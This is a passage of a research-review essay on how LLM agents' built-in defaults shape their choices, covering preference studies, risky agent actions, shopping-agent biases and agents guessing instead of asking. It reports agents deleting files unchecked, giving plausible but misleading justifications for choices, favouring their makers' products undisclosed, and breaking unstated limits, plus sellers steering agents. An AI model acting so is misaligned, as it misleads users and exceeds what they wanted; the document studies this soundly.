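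P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. The preferences are coherent if one set of utilities predicts most of the choices. The fit improved with model size, and the largest models almost never had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the resulting values were alarming. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

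Within weeks, Ariba Khan (a different Khan from the one behind the study of sources), Casper and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o, but used a scale that included "No preference". GPT-4o chose that option for every pair of countries. When the researchers removed it, a hierarchy of countries reappeared. In other tests, they reversed the order of the answer options in survey questions or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between the people of different countries.

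Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this. When they reworded and translated their questions, relabelled the options and inserted pages of programming logs, GPT-4o's rankings barely changed. They also noticed that models sometimes chose "A" whichever outcome it stood for, which they interpreted as a way to express indifference, so they averaged the results over both orders of the options. The two findings are compatible, because GPT-4o's ranking could survive rewording when it has to choose but disappear when it is allowed to decline.

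When a model is asked to compare the value of human lives, "No preference" is the better answer, and the ranking GPT-4o gives when forced to choose is weak evidence that it would sacrifice anyone. But an agent creating a calendar event can't enter "No preference" for the date. Unless it asks the user, it must choose one, so the leanings that matter are the ones that show up only under a forced choice.

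Other studies limit how far a preference carries from one setting to another:

- Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, examined models' estimates of what a person would pay for things. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, $10 should be the fair price of a swap. The models' answers departed from this kind of arithmetic too much for any single set of utilities to reproduce them.
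- *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when answering questionnaires than when playing strategic games.
- Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly.

Zhou and Ackerman repeated the pairwise method with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices not used in the fit. They then gave the models writing tasks in which the best entry would win funding for an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome each entry was for preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. Work written after a plain exhortation to do well won 77 percent of its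 comparisons, so the models could produce better work. In an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, however, agents tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

On this evidence, models tend to choose in regular ways, but calling these tendencies values overstates how consistent they are across contexts. The tendencies affect users whether or not they count as values. If an agent regularly picks a certain restaurant for requests like the user's, that will shape the user's lunches even if the model would name a different favourite on a questionnaire.

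### Describing a risk and taking it

The same mismatch appears when the stakes are higher. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, collected 328 records of simulated agents doing something risky, such as deleting files from a full disk without checking whether they mattered. They tested nine models on each case in three ways:

| Test | What the model had to do | Pass rate |
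|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Judge a short description of the situation and the action | Over 98% |
| Identification | Judge the full record of what the agent did | 60% to 88%, average 78% |
| Execution | Take over just before the risky step and continue safely | 5% to 26%, average 13% |

"Is it risky to delete files without checking them?" and "Free up some space" are different contexts, and the model's parameters give a separate probability distribution over outputs for each. Training can therefore make "yes" nearly certain after the question without making the model likely to check files before deleting them. Tang and colleagues suspect that developers had done most of their safety training on conversations and little on agent tasks.

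The size of the gap between spotting a risk and avoiding it is less certain. Every case was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100 percent on knowledge. The researchers chose cases in which earlier agents had gone wrong, and a pass on execution required the top safety score, so an average of 13 percent doesn't mean that agents act dangerously 87 percent of the time in ordinary use. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025, though the gap was no smaller in the more capable ones.

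Changing the context raised pass rates on execution without any change to the parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 18 to 55 percent with safety guidelines in the prompt, and reached 80 percent when a second copy of the model reviewed each proposed action, working from a summary in general terms. With the same changes, Llama-3.1-70B's rate rose from 5 to 17 and then 45 percent, so the effect of a reminder depends on the model.

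### A matter of degree

These results raise an objection to the idea that a choice can come from the parameters. Every output depends on both θ and x, and no term in the formula depends on only one of them. Even an explicit instruction works only through the parameters, since "small gift" has no effect on a model that never learned what people mean by "small". A default also depends on the context, because it applies only when neither the user nor the operator has specified the choice, for example by setting a price.

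"The model decided" can only mean that a choice depended more on the model's parameters than on the context. The date of Priya's lunch depends heavily on the context, because any model would pick a different date if the calendar were different. The tone of the message depends more on the parameters, since another model with the same context would probably have written it differently. Most values the agent fills in fall between these two cases. For the time of the lunch, the user's word "lunch" rules out nine in the evening, the calendar rules out eleven, and the parameters determine whether the agent picks noon or half past twelve.

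The comparison can mislead when models share a default. If every model made lunch an hour long, swapping models would not change the length, which would then appear to come from the context. To rule out a shared default, someone has to remove the part of the context that decided the outcome and check that the outcome changes. For example, if a calendar entry blocks Wednesday, removing it should move some lunches to Wednesday. Nothing in the context sets the length of the lunch, which suggests that the hour is a default the models share.

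## What do agents buy when the choice is left to them?

Online shops are useful for studying a model's defaults because a researcher can build the whole page and change one detail at a time. If a stapler sells better at the top of the page than at the bottom, and nothing else has changed, the difference is a position effect, meaning that an option's placement alone changes how often buyers choose it.

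For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated online shop called ACES. The agent searches for a kind of product, receives a screenshot of eight listings in two rows of four, and puts one product in the cart. Each listing has a picture, title, price, average rating and number of reviews. The researchers took eight real Amazon listings for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines.

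The agent is asked for a good product of the given kind for a shopper with no particular requirements, and told to use its judgement about what would suit a typical person. The request specifies only the category, much as "a small gift" does.

Most of the results are for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025. The researchers ran them without the separate reasoning stage that many models now go through before they answer. They also kept the shop simple, with no product pages, second page of results or record of the user's past purchases. This makes the choice easy to measure, but an agent that knew the user's taste in candles might choose differently.

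### Each model has its own bestsellers

Allouah and colleagues first ran each product category 1,000 times, changing only the positions of the products. They treated the share of runs in which a model picked a product as the market share that product would have if every customer left the choice to that model.

The shares varied considerably between models. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire in 45 percent of its runs with fitness watches, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in about 25 percent. The agents never bought some products, including the Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers.

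The prompt asks for what suits a typical person, so a perfectly consistent agent would choose the same stapler every time. The zero for the Arrow stapler therefore doesn't mean that nobody should own one. Human customers spread their purchases partly because they want different things, and these agents had no information about what anyone wanted. The differences between the models are harder to justify, since all three were shopping for the same typical person.

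A new version of a model can also change which product sells best. During the study, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, so the researchers repeated some of the runs with the same listings. The most popular office lamp changed from a Torchstar to a Sunmory, and the most popular toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. A Kenmore washing machine lost 26 percentage points of market share. Someone who lets an agent choose their toilet paper could start receiving another brand after such an update, without changing anything themselves or knowing that the model had changed.

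### When one product is plainly better

Ordinary shopping rarely has a right answer, so Allouah and colleagues also built pages that had one. Seven of the eight products were identical, and the eighth was slightly cheaper or had a slightly better rating. An agent failed if it chose any of the seven, so an agent choosing at random would fail 87.5 percent of the time.

| Model | Fails to pick an item 1% cheaper | 5% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rated 0.1 star higher |
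|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The newer models mostly did better, though Claude Sonnet 4 missed the higher rating four times as often as its predecessor. The losses are small. Missing a 1 percent discount on a $40 candle costs the user 40 cents, and the newest models almost never made expensive mistakes, such as ignoring a 10 percent discount.

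The agents' explanations for their failures are more worrying than the failures themselves. Some agents treated all eight products as identical. Others identified the cheaper one but chose another without giving a reason. A third group justified the worse choice on the grounds that it had the "standard" price, or that the low price might be a display error or an outdated listing. Each of these arguments sounds sensible on its own, so a user who reads one before approving a purchase has no obvious reason to object.

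Agents did much better when the prompt stated a requirement. Given a budget, a colour or a brand to look for, the newest models made no mistakes, except that Claude Sonnet 4 chose the wrong colour in 3.8 percent of runs. So a user who asks these models for a pink stapler will nearly always get one.

### How much each feature counts

Real products differ in many ways at once, so Allouah and colleagues randomized the features to measure the effect of each one separately. For every category, they generated 500 versions of the page, each with shuffled positions and random changes to prices, ratings and review counts. In each version, they also put a "Sponsored" tag on one to four products, an "Overall Pick" badge on another, and a notice that only a few were left on yet another. They assigned the badge at random, so if products sell better with it, the badge is the cause.

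The researchers then fitted a conditional logit model, which economists have used since the 1970s to study how people choose among a fixed set of options. It gives each product j a score:

V_j = position + tags + β_price × ln(price) + β_rating × rating + β_reviews × ln(reviews) + θ_j

The last term, θ_j, covers everything about the product that the experiment left alone, such as its brand, title and picture. The scores determine the probability of each choice:

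P(j) = exp(V_j) / (exp(V_1) + exp(V_2) + … + exp(V_8))

Adding an amount b to one product's score multiplies its odds by e^b. For GPT-4.1, the coefficient for the Overall Pick badge is 0.802, and e to that power is about 2.23. Take a product that it chooses 10 percent of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. With the badge the odds become 2.23 to 9, or 19.9 percent. The same calculation gives these results for a product that starts at 10 percent:

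| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 star higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models also preferred cheaper products and products with more reviews. A low-stock notice did little to make the models choose a product, and it made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to choose it.

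The badge was assigned at random in this experiment, so it carried no information about the product. In a real shop it would carry some, and an agent with no other guidance could reasonably give it some weight. But the shop chooses which products get the badge, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash that choice could quadruple a product's sales.

### Where the product sits on the page

The position coefficients work the same way. For GPT-4.1, they are 1.045 for the top row and 1.122, 0.019 and −0.013 for the first, second and third columns. The bottom row and fourth column are the baseline, so their coefficients are zero.

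Suppose all eight products are identical, so everything in the score except position cancels out. The top-left product then scores 1.045 + 1.122 = 2.167, and e^2.167 is 8.73. The bottom-right product scores 0, and e^0 is 1. The exponentials for all eight products add up to 23.36. GPT-4.1 should therefore choose the top-left product with probability 8.73 / 23.36, or about 37 percent, and the bottom-right one with probability 1 / 23.36, or about 4 percent. Without a position effect, each product would have a 12.5 percent chance.

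Here is the same calculation for all three models:

| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

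All three models favour the top row, but they differ in which columns they favour. The top-left corner is the best place on the page with GPT-4.1 but below average with Claude Sonnet 4.

These percentages are calculated from the coefficients, not counted from the agents' choices, and the formula seems to work badly for pages of identical products. By the same coefficients, GPT-4.1 should pick a product rated 0.1 star above seven otherwise identical rivals less than a quarter of the time. In the test with one right answer, it picked that product 85 percent of the time. A difference between products apparently affects the choice far more when it is the only one on the page than when everything varies. If products differ only in position, the true effect of position could be larger than the table suggests.

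A user who gets one of eight identical staplers doesn't care which one it is. Position costs the user something only when the products differ, and the logit model can put a price on that. A feature worth b is as good as multiplying the price by some factor λ, where

λ = exp(−b / β_price)

For GPT-4.1, b is 1.045 for the top row and the price coefficient is −1.612, so λ is about 1.91. A $76 candle in the top row would be about as attractive to the agent as the same candle for $40 in the bottom row. The top row is worth a price increase of 113 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, but only 17 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The larger figures rely somewhat on extrapolation, since about two-thirds of the random price changes were between a 26 percent cut and a 35 percent rise, but even half the estimated effect would be large.

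The Sponsored tag lowered a product's chances of being chosen, but an advert can still raise them overall by moving the product to a better place on the page, which is mainly what sellers pay for. With GPT-4.1, moving up a row adds 1.045 to a product's score and the tag subtracts 0.248, so an advert that lifts a product into the top row still more than doubles its odds.

### Telling the agent to ignore position

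Position still affected the agents' choices when Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshots with a ranked list in structured text, to test whether the agents were just bad at reading images. Such a list is closer to what an agent receives when it connects directly to a shop's database. Other things being equal, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the first of the eight products over the last by odds of 7.5 to 1, and GPT-4.1 did so by 2.9 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the third position, though the researchers ran fewer trials with it.

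The Overall Pick badge had a larger effect in the text lists than in pictures. It raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10 percent to 58 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 56 percent with GPT-4.1 and 73 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The list states whether each product is an overall pick, true or false, in the same plain form as its price and rating, which may make the badge more prominent than a small label in a picture.

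The researchers then added an instruction not to be influenced by position. In another version they also added one short sentence, that the user is price sensitive. The coefficients from the screenshot version of the shop imply the following values for a place in the top row:

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences stated | 105% of the price | 97% |
| "Ignore position" | 80% | 75% |
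| "Ignore position" and price sensitive | 11% | 7% |

The direct instruction barely helped, but a sentence about what the user wanted removed most of the problem. Khan and colleagues' tests with news outlets and Amazon sellers had similar results. Agents may be unable to correct for an influence they don't report having, but they can give more weight to something else.

Telling an agent that the user is price sensitive can make it give price too much weight. For an extra 0.1 star in rating, GPT-4.1 would accept a price about 64 percent higher when the prompt stated no preferences, but only about 5 percent higher when the user was price sensitive. Most people who call themselves price sensitive probably want a tradeoff somewhere between those two. A user who mentions the budget for Priya's present may get a candle that is two dollars cheaper and noticeably worse.

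Position effects can also change without a new version of the model. The researchers ran the same experiment in early August and late September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same results both times, but the top-row coefficient for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.34 to 0.66.

### Descriptions written for agents

If agents respond to a listing in predictable ways, sellers can adapt to them. Allouah and colleagues picked one product at random in each category and had GPT-4.1 act for its seller. The model received a screenshot of the page, the product's features and the sales of all eight products, and suggested a new title. The researchers instructed it not to invent features. They then compared 200 runs using the old title to 200 using the new one, with the same shuffled product positions in both sets.

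The new title made no clear difference in 18 of the 24 combinations of category and buying model. In the other six, it brought gains of 9 to 24 percentage points. The average gain was 2.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

A small change to the mousepad's title was enough to shift purchases. The old title began "Aothia Leather Desk Pad Protector" and mentioned further on that the pad was non-slip and waterproof. The new one described the pad as large and the leather as artificial, and moved the non-slip and waterproof claims towards the front. With GPT-4.1 as the buyer, the pad gained 21.8 points from Amazon Basics, SteelSeries and others. It gained about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and about 2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could be chance.

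Nobody lied to the agent, and the new title is arguably clearer, but the mousepad and its rivals stayed the same. Only one seller could adapt in the experiment, and only once. If all eight had rewritten their titles, most of the gains would probably have cancelled out, as they tend to when every website optimises for the same search engine.

### Two products and one added sentence

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler choice with many more models. They gave 17 models two product pages in separate browser tabs and asked them to put the better product in the cart. They ran more than 80,000 trials with software called ABxLab, which can alter a web page before the agent receives it.

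The 50 pairs came from a simulated shop, and the products in each pair were from the same category and had similar ratings and prices. In two-thirds of the trials, ABxLab added a sentence under one product's title, for example that it was a best seller, that it qualified for free shipping, or that it was the top pick of the product-review site Wirecutter. The researchers ran the experiment once with the original ratings and prices, once with pairs that had equal ratings, and once with pairs that had equal ratings and equal prices.

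The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the probability that the agent chose a product. Figures in parentheses could be due to chance.

| | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Added sentence | Viewed first, all else equal | Added sentence, all else equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17 | 62 | 25 | 13 | (−5) | 53 |
| o3 | (13) | 78 | 15 | 8 | (−4) | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | (−9) | 47 | 33 | 37 | −24 | 56 |
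| Gemini 2.5 Pro | (−2) | 49 | 34 | 31 | −47 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 89 | (3) | (−1) | (1) | 93 | (0) |
| People | (4) | (5) | (9) | 10 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4.1 Nano, a very small model, chose the first product almost regardless of what it was. Most of the other models chose as if they ranked their reasons, usually with the rating first. When the ratings were equal, price became the main factor, and its effect rose from 25 to 76 points on GPT-5 and from 30 to 93 on Llama 4 Maverick. When the prices were equal too, the added sentence or the order of the tabs often determined the choice.

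Agents responded more to whether products differed than to how much they differed. When Cherep and colleagues varied the size of the gaps in a further experiment, even a doubling of the price had only a modest effect on how often agents chose the cheaper product. That is a poor way to shop, because saving fifty dollars should count for more than saving one.

Cherep and colleagues call the agents strongly biased. That description fits the agents' response to the order of the tabs, which has nothing to do with the product, but it fits their response to the other features less well. When two products are otherwise close, choosing the better-rated one isn't a mistake, and "buy one, get one free" is a real saving. The Wirecutter sentence had the largest effect of all, and a careful reviewer's recommendation is worth having if it is genuine. But the agents had only the shop's word for it, so a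 shop that invented the recommendation would get the same result.

The order of the tabs clearly affected only 4 of the 17 models when the products kept their original ratings and prices. When the ratings were equal, it affected 13, most of which favoured the product they viewed second. Order therefore affected the most models when the products were about equally good, which is when it harmed the user least, though it would still matter a great deal to the seller whose product was in the less favoured tab.

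Pictures can sway an agent, as text can. The project's website describes later work in which Cherep and colleagues used an image-editing model to make plausible changes to product pictures, and the changes shifted the choices of both people and models that can process images.

### One line about the user

Real agents often have information about their users. Muse and ChatGPT's dots both build up a memory, so they would probably have more information about a customer than the phrase "a typical person" gives. Experiments with generic prompts can't show what these agents buy for a particular customer.

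Cherep and colleagues tested six of the models with a one-sentence profile of the user. With the sentence "The user doesn't trust recommendations from experts", the effect of an expert's recommendation nearly vanished. When the profile stated that the user highly values such recommendations, the agents followed them almost every time and paid little attention to price or rating. Profiles about budgets and ratings had similar effects. The researchers compare the profiles to switches because a stated preference tended to override the other factors instead of just counting for a little more.

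This is reassuring for users who state a preference and mean it, but less so when the agent has a memory. Suppose a user made a passing complaint about money in October and the agent saved a note that they are on a tight budget. In December the agent could choose Priya's present based on that note instead of its own default, even though the user would happily have spent more on her.

### Would a person have chosen better?

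People also favour products listed at the top of the page. If agents are no worse, a user loses nothing by delegating and saves time. The evidence for this argument is stronger than the talk of biased agents suggests.

People seem to be less easily swayed than the models, and Cherep and colleagues conclude the same. They recruited 30 people online and had each of them make 50 of the same choices as the models. Averaged over order, rating, price and added sentences, the effect was about 7 points for people, against 13 for the least sensitive model and 31 for the most sensitive.

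But the participants had no clear preference for the cheaper product or the better-rated one either. Someone who clicked at random would score zero on every measure and so appear to be the most robust shopper. The participants had to write a short reason for each choice, which makes pure carelessness less likely. Still, a buyer who barely responds to price isn't an obvious standard for an agent. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which people choosing between two items favoured the first by around 30 percent, so human order effects are not always small.

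Allouah and colleagues had no human participants, but they note that their agents responded to price about as strongly as human shoppers do in studies of individual brands. A 1 percent price increase cut a product's sales by roughly 1.6 to 2.2 percent.

In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models and compared them with data on real customers' behavior. The agents searched more widely than the customers did. Like the customers, they were less likely to open listings further down, but rank made less difference to them. Unlike the customers, they were least likely to open the listings in the middle. This may be because language models are known to make less use of material in the middle of a long text.

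Wadi and Ma also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Position affected the final choice mainly at low effort, and every model that neglected options in the middle did so less at higher effort. ACES ran its models without separate reasoning, so the position effects it found are probably near the upper end of what users would see in practice.

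More reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. In the ABxLab trials with equal ratings and prices, the order of the tabs had no clear effect on o3 and GPT-5, which reason before they act. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 also reason first, but they favoured the second product by 47 and 18 points respectively. The company that runs the agent usually decides how much reasoning a task gets, and because reasoning costs money, few companies will want to spend much on it for a small purchase.

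When it comes to position on the page, an agent that reasons may well choose better than its user would, especially if the user seldom looks past the first few results. Agents have other disadvantages. People usually know when they have been lazy about a purchase and can look again if it matters, but an agent that picked a candle because it was at the top left will explain the choice by citing the candle's good reviews. A seller who works out what appeals to one model can also appeal to the agents of everyone who uses that model, whereas human shoppers differ in what wins them over.

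### Newer models and their makers' products

By December 2026, newer versions had replaced most of the models in these experiments. A later poster from the ACES project, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and shows the same pattern. Agents prefer products that are cheaper, better rated and more reviewed. A Sponsored tag makes them less likely to choose a product, while the shop's endorsement makes them much more likely to choose it. The favoured positions differ between models.

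Those models are also about a year old. A current agent probably still gives weight to ratings, price and endorsements. Which position on the page it favours can't be predicted, because a single update changed Gemini's preference. The preview version leaned very slightly towards the bottom row, while the official release clearly preferred the top.

There is some evidence about what the models of late 2026 recommend, but none about what they buy. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, asked leading models to recommend products in 161 categories. Every model had the same first choice in 28 of them, or about one in six, so for most kinds of product the recommendation depends on which model the user has.

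The models also tended to recommend their own makers' products. Asked for a programming agent, Anthropic's models favoured Claude Code, OpenAI's favoured Codex, and Meta's Muse favoured Muse Code, although GPT models sometimes recommended Claude. This need not be deliberate. A developer's documents and test tasks probably mention its own tools more than anyone else's, which makes a model trained on them more likely to name those tools. But a human assistant who always recommended their family's company would normally be expected to disclose the connection, and a user who asks an agent to "get me a good coding tool" may not think to ask who made the agent.

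## Do agents ask when a request is unclear, or do they guess?

An agent can ask the user a clarifying question, such as how much the present for Priya should cost, instead of relying on its model's defaults. How often agents ask depends heavily on what kind of detail is missing.

### Gaps in the goal, the context and the constraints

The goal is the result the user wants. The context here is the background the agent needs to produce that result, such as which person, file or shop the user means. The constraints are limits on how the agent may go about it. A request can leave out any of the three:

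| Request | Gap in the goal | Gap in the context | Gap in the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | "Sort something out with Priya for next week." A lunch, a call or a list of free times? | "Book lunch with Priya at the usual place." They have two. | "Tell Priya when I'm free." May she see what the other appointments are? |
| Writing | "Deal with Priya's email." A summary, a draft or a sent reply? | "Send Priya the notes." The folder holds two sets. | "Tell Priya I can't make Thursday." May the message give the reason? |
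| Buying | "Look into a candle for Priya." A shortlist or an order? | "Get Priya the same candle as last time." The user has bought her three. | "Order Priya a candle." May the agent use the company card? |

A missing constraint is usually harder to notice than a missing goal or missing context, which often leaves the task visibly incomplete. A calendar command, for example, has a field for the date but none for "keep the clinic appointment private".

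An agent can still respect such a limit. In one test in *Capable but Careless* (2026), a user asked an agent to check the calendar and send a colleague the day's busy times. The calendar included a cancer clinic appointment, a harassment complaint and a job interview with a competitor. Claude Opus 4.7 sent only the hours, although the request didn't mention keeping the event titles private.

### What each gap does to the work

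*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind the airport study) compares the three kinds of gap directly. The researchers adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks and wrote one complete and six incomplete versions of each. In the incomplete versions, the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. For example, one complete task is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal is to provide a suitable summary of the file, and the version with a missing goal only names the file.

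The researchers ran every version three times with each pairing of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as complete if it produced the required output through the required steps. It counted as compliant if the agent stayed within the limits stated in the complete version, such as not opening protected files.

| Version of the task | Complete | Compliant | Both | Agent asked a question |
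|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stated | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points and unclear context cut it by 51.3. Agents also used about 60 percent more tokens when the context was unclear, probably because they searched and compared several possible sources. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but they cut compliance by 73.0. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but broke at least one rule in every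 task they finished.

The completion scoring is harsher than it looks. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly asked what to do and waited was scored as failing the task. When a request didn't name a goal, an agent could complete the task only by guessing the goal the researchers had in mind.

### Rules the agent never received

The compliance scores need even more care, because the researchers applied the same rules to every version of a task, including those in which the agent never received them. In one task, the agent finds three possible times for a meeting with a customer and drafts the invitation. The complete version forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and its tool descriptions warn that this material is private and unnecessary. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warnings, and tells the agent to use any such material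 that seems useful. An agent that follows this instruction fails on compliance, though a temporary worker given the same instructions would probably have opened the files too.

The 4.7 percent therefore shows that the models' defaults don't match limits that nobody stated. It doesn't show that agents disobey, and the 98.7 percent compliance with complete instructions suggests that these agents mostly followed the rules they had. Whether agents respect the permissions users give them is a separate question. The ambiguous version is a somewhat fairer test because it keeps a ban on clearly secret material, but it also describes the protected files as part of completing the submission.

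The tasks are also computer work rather than household errands. Only 8 of the 48 involve communication or planning, such as sorting email, finding a restaurant or scheduling a holiday. Most of the others involve data, documents, files or software repairs.

### How often agents ask

Across the six incomplete versions, the agents asked a question in about 14 percent of runs. They asked most often when the goal was missing and least often when a constraint was missing, so they rarely asked about the limits they were most likely to exceed.

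Agents asked much more often in the NullClaw harness (26.6 percent of runs) than in the other three (8.5 to 10.7 percent). Between models, the rate ranged from 6.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna to 18.2 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The large difference between harnesses is mostly due to NullClaw. When it is excluded, the models differ more than the harnesses do. The effect of the harness also varied by model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3 percent of runs in NullClaw and 3.0 percent in OpenClaw, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol asked nearly twice as often in OpenClaw as in NullClaw.

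Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. The same small OpenAI model asked the user in 31.8 percent of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and in 10.5 percent of runs in another harness. They suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user, which makes asking an obvious option.

The benchmark UnderSpecBench consists of maintenance jobs on software systems, such as deleting an old version of some code. Each job comes in versions with progressively vaguer targets, down to phrases like "the old one" that fit several objects. The agents still acted in about 60 percent of runs with the vaguest targets. When they acted, the share of runs in which they changed the right thing and nothing else fell from 67.9 to 8.6 percent.

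Raising the stakes hardly changed how often the agents acted: 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0 percent when it would spread to a shared system. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an obvious question to ask. When a target is vague, the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, but when the action is merely dangerous, no particular fact is missing.

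### Errands on a phone

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested requests closer to the lunch with Priya. Its 130 tasks run on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and belong to one fictional user, whose 3,051 past activities the agent can read. Some details missing from a request are in that history. For example, past bookings identify "my usual restaurant". Other details, such as the number of guests this time, are known only to the user, who is played by another language model.

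Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven models tested, carried out 91.6 percent of the required actions but got everything right in only 47.7 percent of tasks. It chose correctly 76 percent of the time when the history contained the answer and 51 percent when only the user knew it. It asked about 44 percent of the details it needed to ask about, while Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about 11 percent. Between a quarter and two-fifths of what the models asked was unnecessary.

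The researchers found two ways in which agents failed to ask. In a silent guess, the agent noticed that a detail was missing and chose a value anyway. One model often considered asking in its reasoning, then decided against it. In a silent default, the agent never treated the detail as a choice. For example, an agent booking a round trip kept the travel dates the app had filled in.

Access to more of the user's history helped with the first kind of detail but not the second. Agents with more history asked fewer questions, including fewer of the necessary ones. One model's questions covered 34 percent of what only the user knew when it had less history, and 21 percent when it had all of it. Agents with a growing memory, such as Muse and ChatGPT's dots, could develop the same habit. But agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable. This fits the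 finding from AM-Bench and UnderSpecBench that agents tend to ask when something blocks them. They are less likely to ask about Priya's present, because a wrong guess doesn't stop them from finishing the task.

These tests probably overstate how often a guess would go wrong in ordinary use. Where possible, Ning and colleagues made the user want something other than the app's pre-filled value, but designers usually choose those values because many people want them.

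### How guesses add up

As with the seven open points of the lunch, small chances of a wrong guess add up. If an agent guesses each of five points correctly 90 percent of the time, and the guesses are independent, all five match the user's wishes only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). That figure could be as high as 90 percent if the agent's mistakes always occurred together, or as low as 50 percent if no two ever did.

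Mistakes seem to cluster somewhat in the same tasks. Claude Opus 5 got 69 percent of the user's choices right in iPrefBench, which has about three such choices per task. If its mistakes were independent, it would have got all three right in about a third of tasks. It succeeded in more than a third, even though success also required carrying out every action.

By the same calculation, an agent gains most by asking about the point it is least sure of. If it is 90 percent sure of each of five points, asking about one raises the chance of a perfect result only from 59 to 66 percent. If it is instead 97 percent sure of four points and 67 percent sure of the fifth, the price of the gift, the chance is again 59 percent, but asking about the price raises it to 89 percent.

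### Does asking help?

Since nobody answered the questions in AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues estimated what the answers would have been worth. Whenever an agent asked, they replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The estimate works out as

gain = share of runs with a question × average improvement in those runs

When a goal was missing, agents asked 31.8 percent of the time and an answer would add 75.5 points, for an estimated average gain of about 24 points. When a constraint was missing, they asked only 4.9 percent of the time and an answer would add 64.8 points, for an average gain of about 3 points. The second gain is smaller mainly because the agents rarely asked, since an answer would have helped nearly as much. Both estimates assume a full answer and ignore any harm the agent did before asking.

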